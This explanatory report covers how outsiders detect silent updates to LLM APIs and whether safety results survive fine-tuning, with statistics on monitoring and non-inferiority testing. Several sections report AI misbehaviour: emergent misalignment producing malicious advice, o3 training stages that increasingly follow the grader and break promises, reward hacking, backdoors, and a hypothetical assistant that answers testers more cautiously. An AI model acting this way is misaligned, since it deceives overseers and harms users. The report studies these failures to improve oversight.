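The costs are calculated for one new round of sampling an hour at GPT-4.1's prices, with tests reusing the rounds from previous hours. Model equality testing did much worse on this benchmark than in Gao and colleagues' simulations, mainly because many of the changes are small. No method was good at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by adding a small set of weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. One step of LoRA changed a model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning. The ranking is less certain for large commercial models because the largest model in the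 benchmark had 8 billion parameters and the same team designed both the benchmark and the winning method.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 real endpoints from ten providers hourly for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable because the weights are public. Most of the changes would be expected on open-weight models because most of the endpoints served them, but the rate of change was also higher. The closed models came from xAI, OpenAI and Azure, which had 3 suspected changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The other providers had 34 in 31.5 endpoint-years, roughly four times the rate.

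These changes are suspected rather than confirmed because nobody outside the companies knows what happened. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier cases. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

The main limit is access to log-probabilities, which only 164 of the 710 responding endpoints on OpenRouter (23%) returned. Providers can also unintentionally make the method more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there.

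### Prompts on the border between two answers

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get similar sensitivity from the text alone by choosing prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied. They call these *border inputs*. If the scores of the top two tokens differ by δ, and no other token comes close, the leading one has a probability of

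1 / (1 + exp(−δ / T))

Suppose an update moves the scores of the top two tokens from an exact tie to a gap of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the leading token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take a huge number of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to over 99.99%. But if one token already scores far above the rest, a low temperature makes the update harder to detect, because the model gives the same answer before and after it.

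In the method, called B3IT, the tester first sends a large number of one-token prompts at temperature zero, three times each. Prompts that produce more than one answer are kept as "border inputs". Rounding and server load create many ties for the most likely token in practice, although exact ties should hardly ever occur. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input for 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how many prompts they tried and how they queried reasoning models. The tester then samples each border input 50 times to record its usual answers.

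In its simplest form, the later check samples the prompt again and reports a change if a token appears in one set of answers but not in the other. If k tokens are tied, with n₁ reference samples and n₂ new ones, the probability of a false alarm is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

For two tied tokens, 50 reference samples and only 3 new ones, this comes to 25%, because the three new samples, like three fair coin tosses, all come out the same a quarter of the time. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a more forgiving rule that averages the difference in token frequencies over five prompts.

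On a wider version of TinyChange with nine models, that rule reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year, while model equality testing reached 0.61 at about the same cost. In a live trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and counted a change only if the difference stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition. On one of them, the change was Together AI's announced switch from Mistral-7B to the larger Ministral. Detecting it is good evidence that the method works, though replacing a whole model is about the easiest change to detect.

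### False alarms in continuous monitoring

A 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable for a single audit, but a monitor that tests hourly runs 8,760 tests a year, which would produce an average of 438 false alarms for each endpoint. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on the first day would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. Tests that reuse earlier samples aren't independent, and their false alarms tend to come in clusters, which look even more like a real change.

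The log-probability study covered 42.8 endpoint-years, so a test with a 5% false-positive rate would have produced about 18,700 false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues instead reported a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. This rule is strict enough that most of the 37 suspected changes are believable. But its error rate is unknown, and it must have missed many small changes of the kind the method detects in TinyChange.

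The simplest correction for repeated tests, called Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For a year of hourly tests, each p-value would have to be below 0.0000057. A permutation test on ten samples from each period cannot produce a p-value that low. There are only 184,756 ways to split twenty samples into two groups of ten, and swapping the groups gives the same S, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/184,756, or about 0.000011. The monitor would never raise an alarm, even if the provider replaced the model completely, unless it used more samples in each test or ran fewer tests.

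*Sequential tests* allow a tester to look as often as they like. One kind works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The monitor starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it after each new result by a factor that averages 1 if nothing has changed. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits how often luck alone can make the total large:

P(the total ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches 20. If the model hasn't changed, the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm is at most 5%, however long it runs.

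For example, suppose a test has a 5% chance of a significant result when nothing has changed. The monitor could multiply its total by 5 after a significant result and by 0.79 after any other, since 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 0.79 is about 1. If the model changes at the start so that half the tests come out significant, the total roughly doubles every hour and passes 20 in four or five hours. If the model changes after a long stable period, the total would already be tiny and the alarm would come much later, so practical versions use earlier results to adjust the size of each bet. Each test also needs fresh samples.

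In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) monitored an AI model that grades other models' answers, and repeated an ordinary 5% significance test on a moving window each time a new score arrived. The test gave a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

Engineers have used another approach in factories since the 1950s. As *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, the monitor updates a running statistic W and raises an alarm at the first time t when

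Wₜ > b

A common choice for the detection statistic W is CUSUM, which adds up how far each result exceeds its normal level and resets to zero whenever the sum turns negative. The sum grows when a small shift persists, while the effect of an isolated odd result fades. Raising the alarm threshold b reduces false alarms but slows detection.

Monitoring can take a long time to raise an alarm. In one experiment in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), a question-answering model's true error rate passed the allowed level at step 280, and the alarm came at around step 500. A delay of a few days is probably fine for a model updated every six weeks, but Cursor's Composer changes so often that even a daily check could compare versions several updates apart.

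### Harmless changes that trigger alarms

An alarm means the answers changed, but the cause may be trivial. New graphics chips or a different batching program can shift log-probabilities without any effect a user would notice. Chauvin and colleagues say their method can't distinguish an infrastructure change from a new model. They think providers should disclose both, because either can affect whether research is reproducible.

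Hosting changes can also do harm. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. The bugs went unnoticed for weeks, according to the border-input study. A monitor that detected only new weights would have missed them.

Testers can make a method tolerate harmless differences, but this makes it less sensitive. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with hosts that may secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. Honest hosts differ in temperature, default system prompt and penalties for repeated words, so the test uses a *composite null hypothesis*, which counts a range of settings as legitimate. It runs the claimed model locally to measure how surprising each answer is, fits one temperature to the whole batch to absorb differences in settings, and counts the answers that remain very surprising.

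On 26 endpoints that appeared honest, *API-TAIL* had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9%. In 13 of 16 settings, it had at least 69% power with 200 requests against a host that replaced 10% of its answers. An adapted version of model equality testing, calibrated to tolerate the same legitimate settings, had no power in the main comparisons. In one setting, *API-TAIL* never detected 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. The substitute there was the previous release of the same model, served by its own developer. This is discouraging for anyone trying to detect updates, because a new version is often very similar to the old one.

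The method also needs the model's weights, so it can't check GPT or Claude. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, 2026) uses only text, but it compares a reseller's answers with those from a trusted endpoint. When the developer silently updates the model, the only trusted comparison is a record that somebody made before the update.

### Dangerous changes that trigger none

A monitor that detects no change is weak evidence of safety, since a dangerous change may affect only a few prompts. If an update changes a model's answers to one prompt in 10,000, a tester who draws 250 prompts at random from ordinary use has about a 2.5% chance of including an affected one. A fixed set of 25 Wikipedia passages would probably never include one.

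How easily a change can be detected depends heavily on how the provider makes it. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, so it usually shifts the answer to "x" even when the training was about something else. If someone used it to plant a *backdoor* (harmful behaviour that appears only after a secret phrase), log-probability tracking might well show that the model had changed, but it wouldn't reveal the backdoor. The same change made with a small amount of LoRA would be much harder to detect. A new system prompt would probably be detectable, because the model reads it before the "x".

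*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest host could hide a change by spotting unusual queries and sending them to the original model. An hourly request consisting of the letter "x" is easy to spot. Chauvin and colleagues reply that being caught rerouting queries would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That seems right for large companies with a lot to lose, but less so for a small reseller.

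Filters are the biggest gap for safety, and a monitor can miss a change in one even if the provider isn't deceiving anyone. A filter that blocks requests for help with weapons has no effect on an innocuous prompt. If the provider removed it, the prompt "x" would get the same answer as before, with the same log-probabilities, and only someone who sent requests about weapons would notice.

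## Whether a safety result holds for a slightly changed model

Outsiders struggle to tell whether a model has changed. The developer knows, and has to decide which safety tests to repeat. Repeating all of them after every update would take a lot of time and money, so a developer may well repeat only some. For the rest, it relies on an argument like this one:

1. Version n was safe in some respect when somebody tested it.
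2. Version n+1 differs only slightly from version n in its weights or its training.
3. Small differences produce small changes in behaviour.
4. So version n+1 is still safe in that respect.

Premise 1 usually has decent evidence, though only for the behaviour the test measured. Premise 2 is vague because "slightly" could refer to how far the weights moved, how many of them moved, or how much new data the developer used. An update can be small on one of these measures and large on another.

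Premise 3 can't be true of behaviour in general. Companies *fine-tune* models, which means training them further on a small specialised dataset, because this is a cheap way to change what they do. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, note that training less than 1% of a model's parameters typically brings large gains on the chosen task. The developer needs a narrower claim, that a small update does little to behaviour it wasn't aimed at. For a safety score S and a distance d between the two versions, the claim would be

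|S(n+1) − S(n)| ≤ L × d

where L limits how fast the score can move. If developers knew L, they could work out how large an update an old result would survive, but test results don't reveal it. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove that passing tests of visible behaviour, however many, cannot guarantee how a model will behave after a further update. They do not claim that such failures commonly arise in ordinary training. The case for premise 3 therefore has to rest on what has happened to real models after updates.

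### Training on harmless data

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) is the best-known early evidence against premise 3. The researchers trained two models for one pass through Alpaca or Dolly, which are datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave each model the same harmful requests before and after this training, and GPT-4 judged the responses.

| Model | Training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
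|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Safety consistently fell more on requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on others, so a spot check on the wrong category could have missed much of the damage. Mixing 250 examples of safe behaviour into the Alpaca training data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 21.8%, but using 1,000 examples did no better.

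Later work found that much of this was avoidable. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, trained small Llama models on Dolly and cut unsafe answers from 16.0% to 4.6% by choosing better training settings, such as a lower learning rate. The models remained about as useful. With another harmless dataset, ORCA, the rate was close to zero even without these changes. These figures come from a crude measure that counts an answer as safe if it contains a standard refusal phrase.

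Vishnubhotla and colleagues ran a broader test, training four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, with four combinations of settings and five passes through the data. They then sent each version 1,840 unsafe requests. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and less common after that. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models gave harmful answers about as often as before the training, one of the smaller models gave fewer, and only the smallest gave more on average. Testing after the second pass would therefore have led to a different conclusion than testing after the fifth.

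Some of the apparent harm was also a measurement error. After training on multiple-choice science questions, one model answered unsafe requests with single characters. Llama Guard, the AI model that judged the answers, marked many of these as unsafe, although a single character can't help anyone cause harm.

In *HyperSafe* (2026), fine-tuning still raised average rates of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%, with some of the worst results after training on instruction following. These studies suggest that fine-tuning on harmless data can badly weaken refusals but often doesn't, depending on the dataset and settings. Most of the models tested are small or old. A large developer can also mix safety training into its own updates and test the result, so these rates probably overstate the risk from a routine update to a commercial model.

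### Narrow training with broad effects

The studies of harmless data looked for a loss of refusals, but other side effects can be much stranger. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe one that they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning, and then asked it eight questions unrelated to code. It gave malicious answers 20% of the time, such as suggesting a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband, while the original GPT-4o never did. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

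Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. Training on secure code didn't cause it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for insecure code, for example for teaching. They therefore suspect that the intent implied by the examples matters more than the code itself.

The fine-tuned models usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, so a developer who repeated only a refusal test would have seen little change and concluded that the old result still held. A sensible company wouldn't deliberately train its main model on insecure code, but it could produce the same effect by accident through *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to exploit loopholes in how its training scores it. Betley and colleagues cite other work in which reward hacking had this effect.

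Other researchers have found the effect less general than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original eight questions were picked because they gave interesting answers, and that the rate on 48 questions chosen in advance was 6%. They wrote 240 prompts and compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code, repeating the training with a second random seed. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

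Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models at intervals during training. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference between the insecure and secure versions stayed close to zero until step 8 of 40 and then grew sharply. Stopping at step 8 would have avoided the problem, and the model had already learned 93% of the coding task by then. Early stopping worked about this well in five of the seven affected runs. Betley and colleagues had concluded from one smaller model that it probably wouldn't work, but Schreiber and Goldstein tested many more models. Whether or not early stopping works, the sudden change weakens premise 3, because two versions only a few training steps apart can behave quite differently.

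*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the misbehaviour depended heavily on seemingly minor features of the training data. In its first experiments, a few good examples appeared to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but most of that effect came from differences in answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models and found that the two newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible, with Qwen3.8-27B barely changing. This is encouraging, but both models are far below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects, and the comparison used only one training run per model and dataset.

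The same line of work also casts doubt on premise 1. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation, which is closer to how bad data would get into a real update. On the standard questions, under 0.4% of the models' answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues then added a system prompt asking for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembles the coding data. With this prompt, 22.3% of answers were misaligned when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code.

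In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Versions n and n+1 could both have a fault like this and pass the same tests, so repeating those tests wouldn't reveal it.

### A tendency that grew during training

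Most fine-tuning experiments add something unusual to a finished model, but Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied four stages of one training run for OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores the model's answers. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically.

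To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of the model and trained them on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, in a task it could complete only by breaking the promise. The measure was

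gap = (promises broken when the grader rewards completion) − (promises broken when the grader rewards honesty)

The gap was 16 points (40% − 24%) early in training and 78 points (87% − 9%) late in training. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also measured all four stages on 14 coding tests, using preferences as trivial as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average, the models increasingly followed the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set users against leadership, the results changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to the documents. The trend toward following the grader was strong on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two.

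These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that people used. The early and late stages were also far apart, so the study doesn't show that one small update can cause a jump. But it does show how an ordinary test could mislead a developer. When the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, the late version broke fewer promises than the early one (9% compared with 24%), so a developer who tested only under that condition would have judged the late version safer.

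### What system cards show about successive versions

Most of this evidence comes from researchers who were looking for failures, but ordinary updates often change very little. The study by Bakman and colleagues included two ordinary open models, each given a single training step on harmless data. On three sets of harmful requests, Llama 3.2 3B's safety scores moved by at most 1.2 percentage points. Mistral 7B's scores mostly moved by less than three points, although on one set the score fell from 85.2% to 78.6% after training on school maths problems.

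Comparisons between commercial models also give the argument some support. According to AI Productivity's summary of the system card, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored about the same as GPT-5.2 Thinking on OpenAI's standard safety tests, except for significant improvements on self-harm and non-violent illicit activity. The two models are separate named releases, so the difference between them was probably larger than a routine update would make. If most scores stay about the same after a change of that size, they will probably stay about the same after a smaller one.

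Other comparisons in 2026 were less reassuring. Anthropic described the safety results of Claude Mythos 5.1 as mixed compared with those of Mythos 5. GPT-5.5 Instant scored more than 16 points lower on gore prompts than its predecessor. Scores can also improve a lot. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But this was a change of flagship model, and OpenAI had worked specifically on this weakness, so the improvement is weak evidence about the side effects of updates.

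System cards also omit the updates most relevant to this question, such as the later changes to GPT-5.5 Instant, so outsiders can't count how many of those updates left safety scores unchanged. The o4-mini update that OpenAI withdrew suggests that some small updates change safety scores.

### A guarantee and a well-supported expectation

A developer can't get a guarantee from past tests, but a good record can support an expectation, and simple statistics show how strong that expectation is. Suppose a developer has measured a score before and after n updates of the same kind, and it has never fallen by more than an agreed amount. If the next update is like the others, the upper 95% confidence limit on the chance of such a fall is

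1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 30 updates lowered the score, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that an update lowers it is about 10%. After 300 such updates, the limit is about 1%. For the six chat-latest snapshots of 2026, it would be 39% even if none of them had lowered the score. Frequent updates make this evidence easier to gather, and Cursor could collect 300 results for Composer in roughly two months.

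The calculation assumes that the updates are independent and similar. A new source of training data or a different reward would break that assumption, and the developer should then give the old record much less weight. A developer can also justify skipping a test only if it has built up a record by running that test after many earlier updates.

How much risk is acceptable depends on the harm. A 1% chance that a model becomes slightly worse at declining to write gore is probably tolerable, but the same chance that it starts helping people make biological weapons is not. The expectation also covers only what the developer measured. A perfect record on refusals, for example, would not show whether the model flatters users, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar caution that an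 absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Models that learn during use

The continuity argument assumes that version n+1 stays fixed for long enough to be tested, even if nobody tests it. In *continual learning*, the weights change while the model serves users, so there is never a final version to test and the developer would have to rely on the argument all the time. According to the January 2026 essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models and was still some way off.

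Continual learning changes a model's weights, whereas the memory features that chatbots already have look up saved facts or documents and leave the weights the same. If a saved document is harmful, deleting it removes the problem, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

The essay's hypothetical coding assistant could drift in other ways besides refusing less often. It could gradually become better at exploiting software vulnerabilities through legitimate discussions with security researchers. The developer's original measurement of its hacking ability would then be too low, even if the assistant refused as often as before. The assistant might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and answer them more cautiously than questions from ordinary users.

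If a model is tested more often, it could learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer. A developer could exclude its own test conversations from the training data, but it would be harder to exclude those of outside testers who don't identify themselves.

One proposal in the essay is a *drift bound*, which would require the model in use to stay within some measurable distance of the version that somebody tested:

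D(current model, tested model) ≤ δ

If the distance exceeded δ, the developer would have to test again. Choosing the distance measure D is the hard part. Distance between weights would be easy to calculate, but the fine-tuning experiments suggest that it could be a poor guide to safety. Differences in behaviour on a fixed set of prompts would be more relevant, though this comparison would probably miss a change confined to a narrow topic such as fishing trips. The essay also proposes keeping detailed logs of what the model has learned, which would help investigators after something went wrong.

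Developers could also monitor the model's internal features. If researchers knew which features produced refusals, a developer could check after every batch of learning that those features were still there. This might reveal damage before it showed up in the model's answers. But current methods for finding these features are designed for a model that stays fixed, and researchers don't yet have mature methods for tracking them as the weights change.

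## Comparing each update with the last version or with a fixed one

When a developer repeats a safety test after an update, it has to decide which older version to compare the new score with. A *rolling baseline* is the version that the update replaces, so it changes with every update. A *fixed baseline* is an early version that the developer approved after a full evaluation, and it stays the same through later updates. The strictest option is to compare the new version with every version the developer has approved so far.

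Published comparisons often use a rolling baseline. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, for example, compares it with GPT-5.3 Instant, the model it replaced. With this kind of baseline, many small losses can add up to a large one even though no single comparison looks bad. Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for the next generation of trials, so that effectiveness falls over time. Whether this has happened to the safety of any commercial AI model is unknown, because developers publish few scores for successive updates.

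### Testing that a new version is no worse

A *non-inferiority test* checks whether a new version is worse than an old one by more than a set amount, the *non-inferiority margin*. The developer tolerates a small loss because the new version has other advantages. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives lower cost and a simpler design as examples.

Let p_old and p_new be the shares of harmful requests that the two versions refuse, and let Δ be the margin. In the form that *Multiple testing* (2026) gives, the hypotheses are

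H₀: p_new − p_old ≤ −Δ (the new version is unacceptably worse)

H₁: p_new − p_old > −Δ (any loss is within the margin)

The test starts from the assumption that the update is unacceptable, and the developer needs evidence against that assumption. At a one-sided error rate of 5%, the update passes if

(measured p_new − measured p_old) − 1.645 × SE > −Δ

SE is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the measured difference. If each version answers n prompts of its own,

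SE = √{[p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new)] / n}

An update that costs exactly the margin passes 5% of the time, and worse updates pass less often.

Suppose the original version correctly refuses 95% of harmful requests and every update lowers that rate by one percentage point. The margin is two points, and each version answers 10,000 prompts. For the first update, the standard error is 0.32 points, so the update passes if the measured drop is below 2 − 1.645 × 0.32, or about 1.47 points. A true drop of one point passes about 93% of the time. With later updates, the chance of passing against the previous version falls slowly, because a refusal rate further from 100% varies more between samples.

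| Update | True refusal rate | Passes against previous version | Passes against original version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| 2 | 93% | 89% | 5% |
| 3 | 92% | 85% | Almost never |
| 4 | 91% | 81% | Almost never |
| 5 | 90% | 78% | Almost never |

If the developer uses fresh prompts for each comparison with the previous version, all five updates pass about 44% of the time. Those passes are correct, because each update actually raised compliance with harmful requests by less than two percentage points. But after all five updates, the model complies with 10% of harmful requests, twice as many as at the start.

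With the fixed baseline, the second update uses up the whole margin, and the third exceeds it by bringing the total loss to three points. The third update would pass about three times in a million. In general, a fixed baseline limits the total loss to Δ, apart from testing errors, whereas a rolling baseline allows a loss of up to Δ with each update.

Real updates don't all lower the score by a point. If gains were as common as losses, a rolling baseline would probably do little harm, since the gains would pass and the test would block the biggest losses. The case for a fixed baseline is strongest when something pushes every update in the same direction, as with the hypothetical coding assistant whose users object to refusals.

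### Failing to find a drop

A simpler rule is to block an update only if the score falls by a statistically significant amount. With 1,000 prompts per version, the first update in the example passes this rule about 75% of the time. The table shows the results of both rules for that update, which has a true loss of one point, as the number of prompts changes.

| Prompts per version | Passes if no significant drop | Passes non-inferiority test |
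|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 7% | 93% |

Under the simpler rule, a developer can make an update more likely to pass by testing it less. But with a large test, the rule usually blocks an update whose loss the developer had decided to accept.

In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated a similar mistake. Their update lowered the true score by 2.2 points, slightly more than the tolerance of 2 points. Each version answered 512 examples. One gate blocked the update only if the loss was significantly greater than the tolerance, and it released the update in 92.7% of trials. An exact non-inferiority test released it in 2.9%.

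They then split the test into 32 categories, with the harm in only one of them. The first gate now released the harmful update in 99.7% of trials, because it corrected for running 32 tests and so required stronger evidence of harm in each. The non-inferiority test needs no such correction if the update has to pass in every category. A harmful update is then released only if it passes in the category it damaged, which happens at most 5% of the time and happened in 2.6% of the simulated trials.

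Requiring an update to pass in every category makes good updates fail more often. An update with a 93% chance of passing in each of ten independent categories passes in all ten slightly less than half the time. When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on a small public dataset of digits, it kept the old model in every run, even where further training had raised average accuracy, because there was too little data to certify the new one.

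Giving both versions the same prompts can reduce the amount of data needed, because the score then changes only on prompts where one version succeeds and the other fails. If the first update causes new failures on 1.5% of prompts and fixes old ones on 0.5%, about 2,000 shared prompts would be as informative as 10,000 separate prompts for each version. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) already makes paired comparisons, testing old and new versions of several model families on the same 40 scenarios. But 40 is far too few for a two-point margin. In one comparison between two different models, a gap of 19.1 points had a 95% interval from 3.7 to 34.9.

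### Choosing the margin

According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, drug regulators consider two limits on how much worse a new drug can be than an older one, and use the narrower. One limit preserves a share of the older drug's benefit over a placebo, typically at least half. The other is the largest loss that is clinically acceptable. Preserving half the benefit would be a poor standard for refusals, because if safety training raised a model's refusal rate from 45% to 95%, the rule would tolerate a fall to 70%. The acceptable loss therefore has to come from a judgement about the harm it would cause.

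A single margin can't suit every harm. At a refusal rate of 95%, a two-point drop raises the rate of harmful answers from 5% to 7%. At 99.9%, the same drop raises it from 0.1% to 2.1%, a 21-fold increase. A margin of 0.1 points would make more sense there, since harmful answers could at most double. Showing with 80% power that an update with no effect stays within that margin takes about 12,400 prompts per version.

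The developer should also fix the margin before seeing the results. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of AI decision models, preregistered a two-point margin for accuracy and kept it for later comparisons. Two points was about the smallest margin its paired data could support. That is a practical reason for choosing it, but it doesn't show that a two-point loss is harmless. The audit recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action costs much more than a human review.

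Even with a good margin, a model can pass because the test is too insensitive to detect a difference. *Through the looking glass*, an article on drug trials, explains that a superiority trial shows it can detect a difference whenever it succeeds, while a non-inferiority trial can succeed without detecting one. European regulators therefore suggest including a placebo group where it is ethical. A developer could similarly run the same safety test on a model without safety training. If that model scored nearly as well as the released one, a pass would be weak evidence of safety.

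Mixing the two groups also makes them look more alike. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%. A router could have the same effect on a model test. In the worked example, if it sent 10% of the new version's prompts to the original model, a true loss of two points would look like 1.8, and the test would pass the new version about 15% of the time instead of 5%.

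### Approval policies in simulated medical software

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) contains the most detailed comparison of baselines. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied how a regulator might let a company update diagnostic software under rules agreed in advance. They simulated a program with two scores, sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if neither score fell by more than five points and at least one improved.

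The Reset policy tests each proposed update against the last approved version, and the Baseline policy tests it against the original. Both use a 5% error rate for each test, and neither limits errors over the whole series of tests. Two other policies, BAC and BABR, compare each proposal with all previously approved versions and do limit errors over the series. The simulations also included two policies for comparison, one that approves every proposal and one that never updates the model.

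In the first simulation, the developer's proposals got steadily worse. Each one lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which score fell. Each step was acceptable, but after two steps both scores were 1.25 points lower. Bio-creep occurred consistently under Reset, which approved about nine updates on average, and sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5%. Sensitivity stayed near 78% under the other three testing policies.

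The second simulation was kinder to Reset. Proposals improved for fifteen rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement.

| Policy | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Alternating: average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 76.2% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 76.6% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 79.1% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 78.7% |
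| BABR | 77.7% | 78.7% |

Baseline did worst of the four policies that tested anything, and not much better than approving everything. The original version was weak, at 69.7%, so once the software had improved, an update that made it worse could still easily beat the original. Baseline approved about 42 updates, and its worst fifteen-round stretch contained an average of 6.3 bad approvals. In Feng and colleagues' figures, its average performance was higher than that of approving everything or never updating, although they describe it as the worst of all.

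The same thing could happen to a safety score. If a model's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 95% to 99%, a later version at 94% would still pass a comparison with the fixed 95% baseline if the margin were two points. The rate of harmful answers would have risen sixfold, from 1% to 6%. Comparing with all previous versions would catch this, because the version at 99% would be one of them.

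For that comparison, the developer should rerun the old versions rather than just look up their scores, because the highest score on record is partly luck. If twenty versions all had a true refusal rate of 95% and each answered 10,000 prompts, the best of the twenty scores would be around 95.4%. Rerunning requires *frozen references*, which are old snapshots that the developer keeps callable to test beside new ones. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* uses similar reasoning for drugs. It tests all the treatment lengths in one trial to avoid the risk of bio-creep that comes from testing progressively shorter treatments one after another.

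### An error budget for many updates

Bad approvals accumulate over many updates, much as false alarms do in continuous monitoring. BAC limits the total with a method called *alpha-investing*, which treats the chance of a mistake as a budget:

1. The regulator sets the largest acceptable number of expected bad approvals over a run of updates. Feng and colleagues used 0.2 over fifteen rounds.
2. Each new proposal spends part of this budget. Testing it at a 1% error rate costs 0.01.
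3. Once a test is old enough to fall outside the fifteen-round window, the amount it cost returns to the budget.
4. If the budget runs out, new proposals have to wait until some of it returns.

BAC compares each proposed update with the approved versions in order, oldest first, and stops at the first failure. Because the order is set in advance, each comparison can use the full error rate rather than a share of it.

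BABR also adds to the budget whenever a version proves better than the current *benchmark*, the last version that proved better than its predecessor. It therefore allows more mistakes when the software is improving. Without some way to replenish the budget, the policy would eventually be unable to approve anything.

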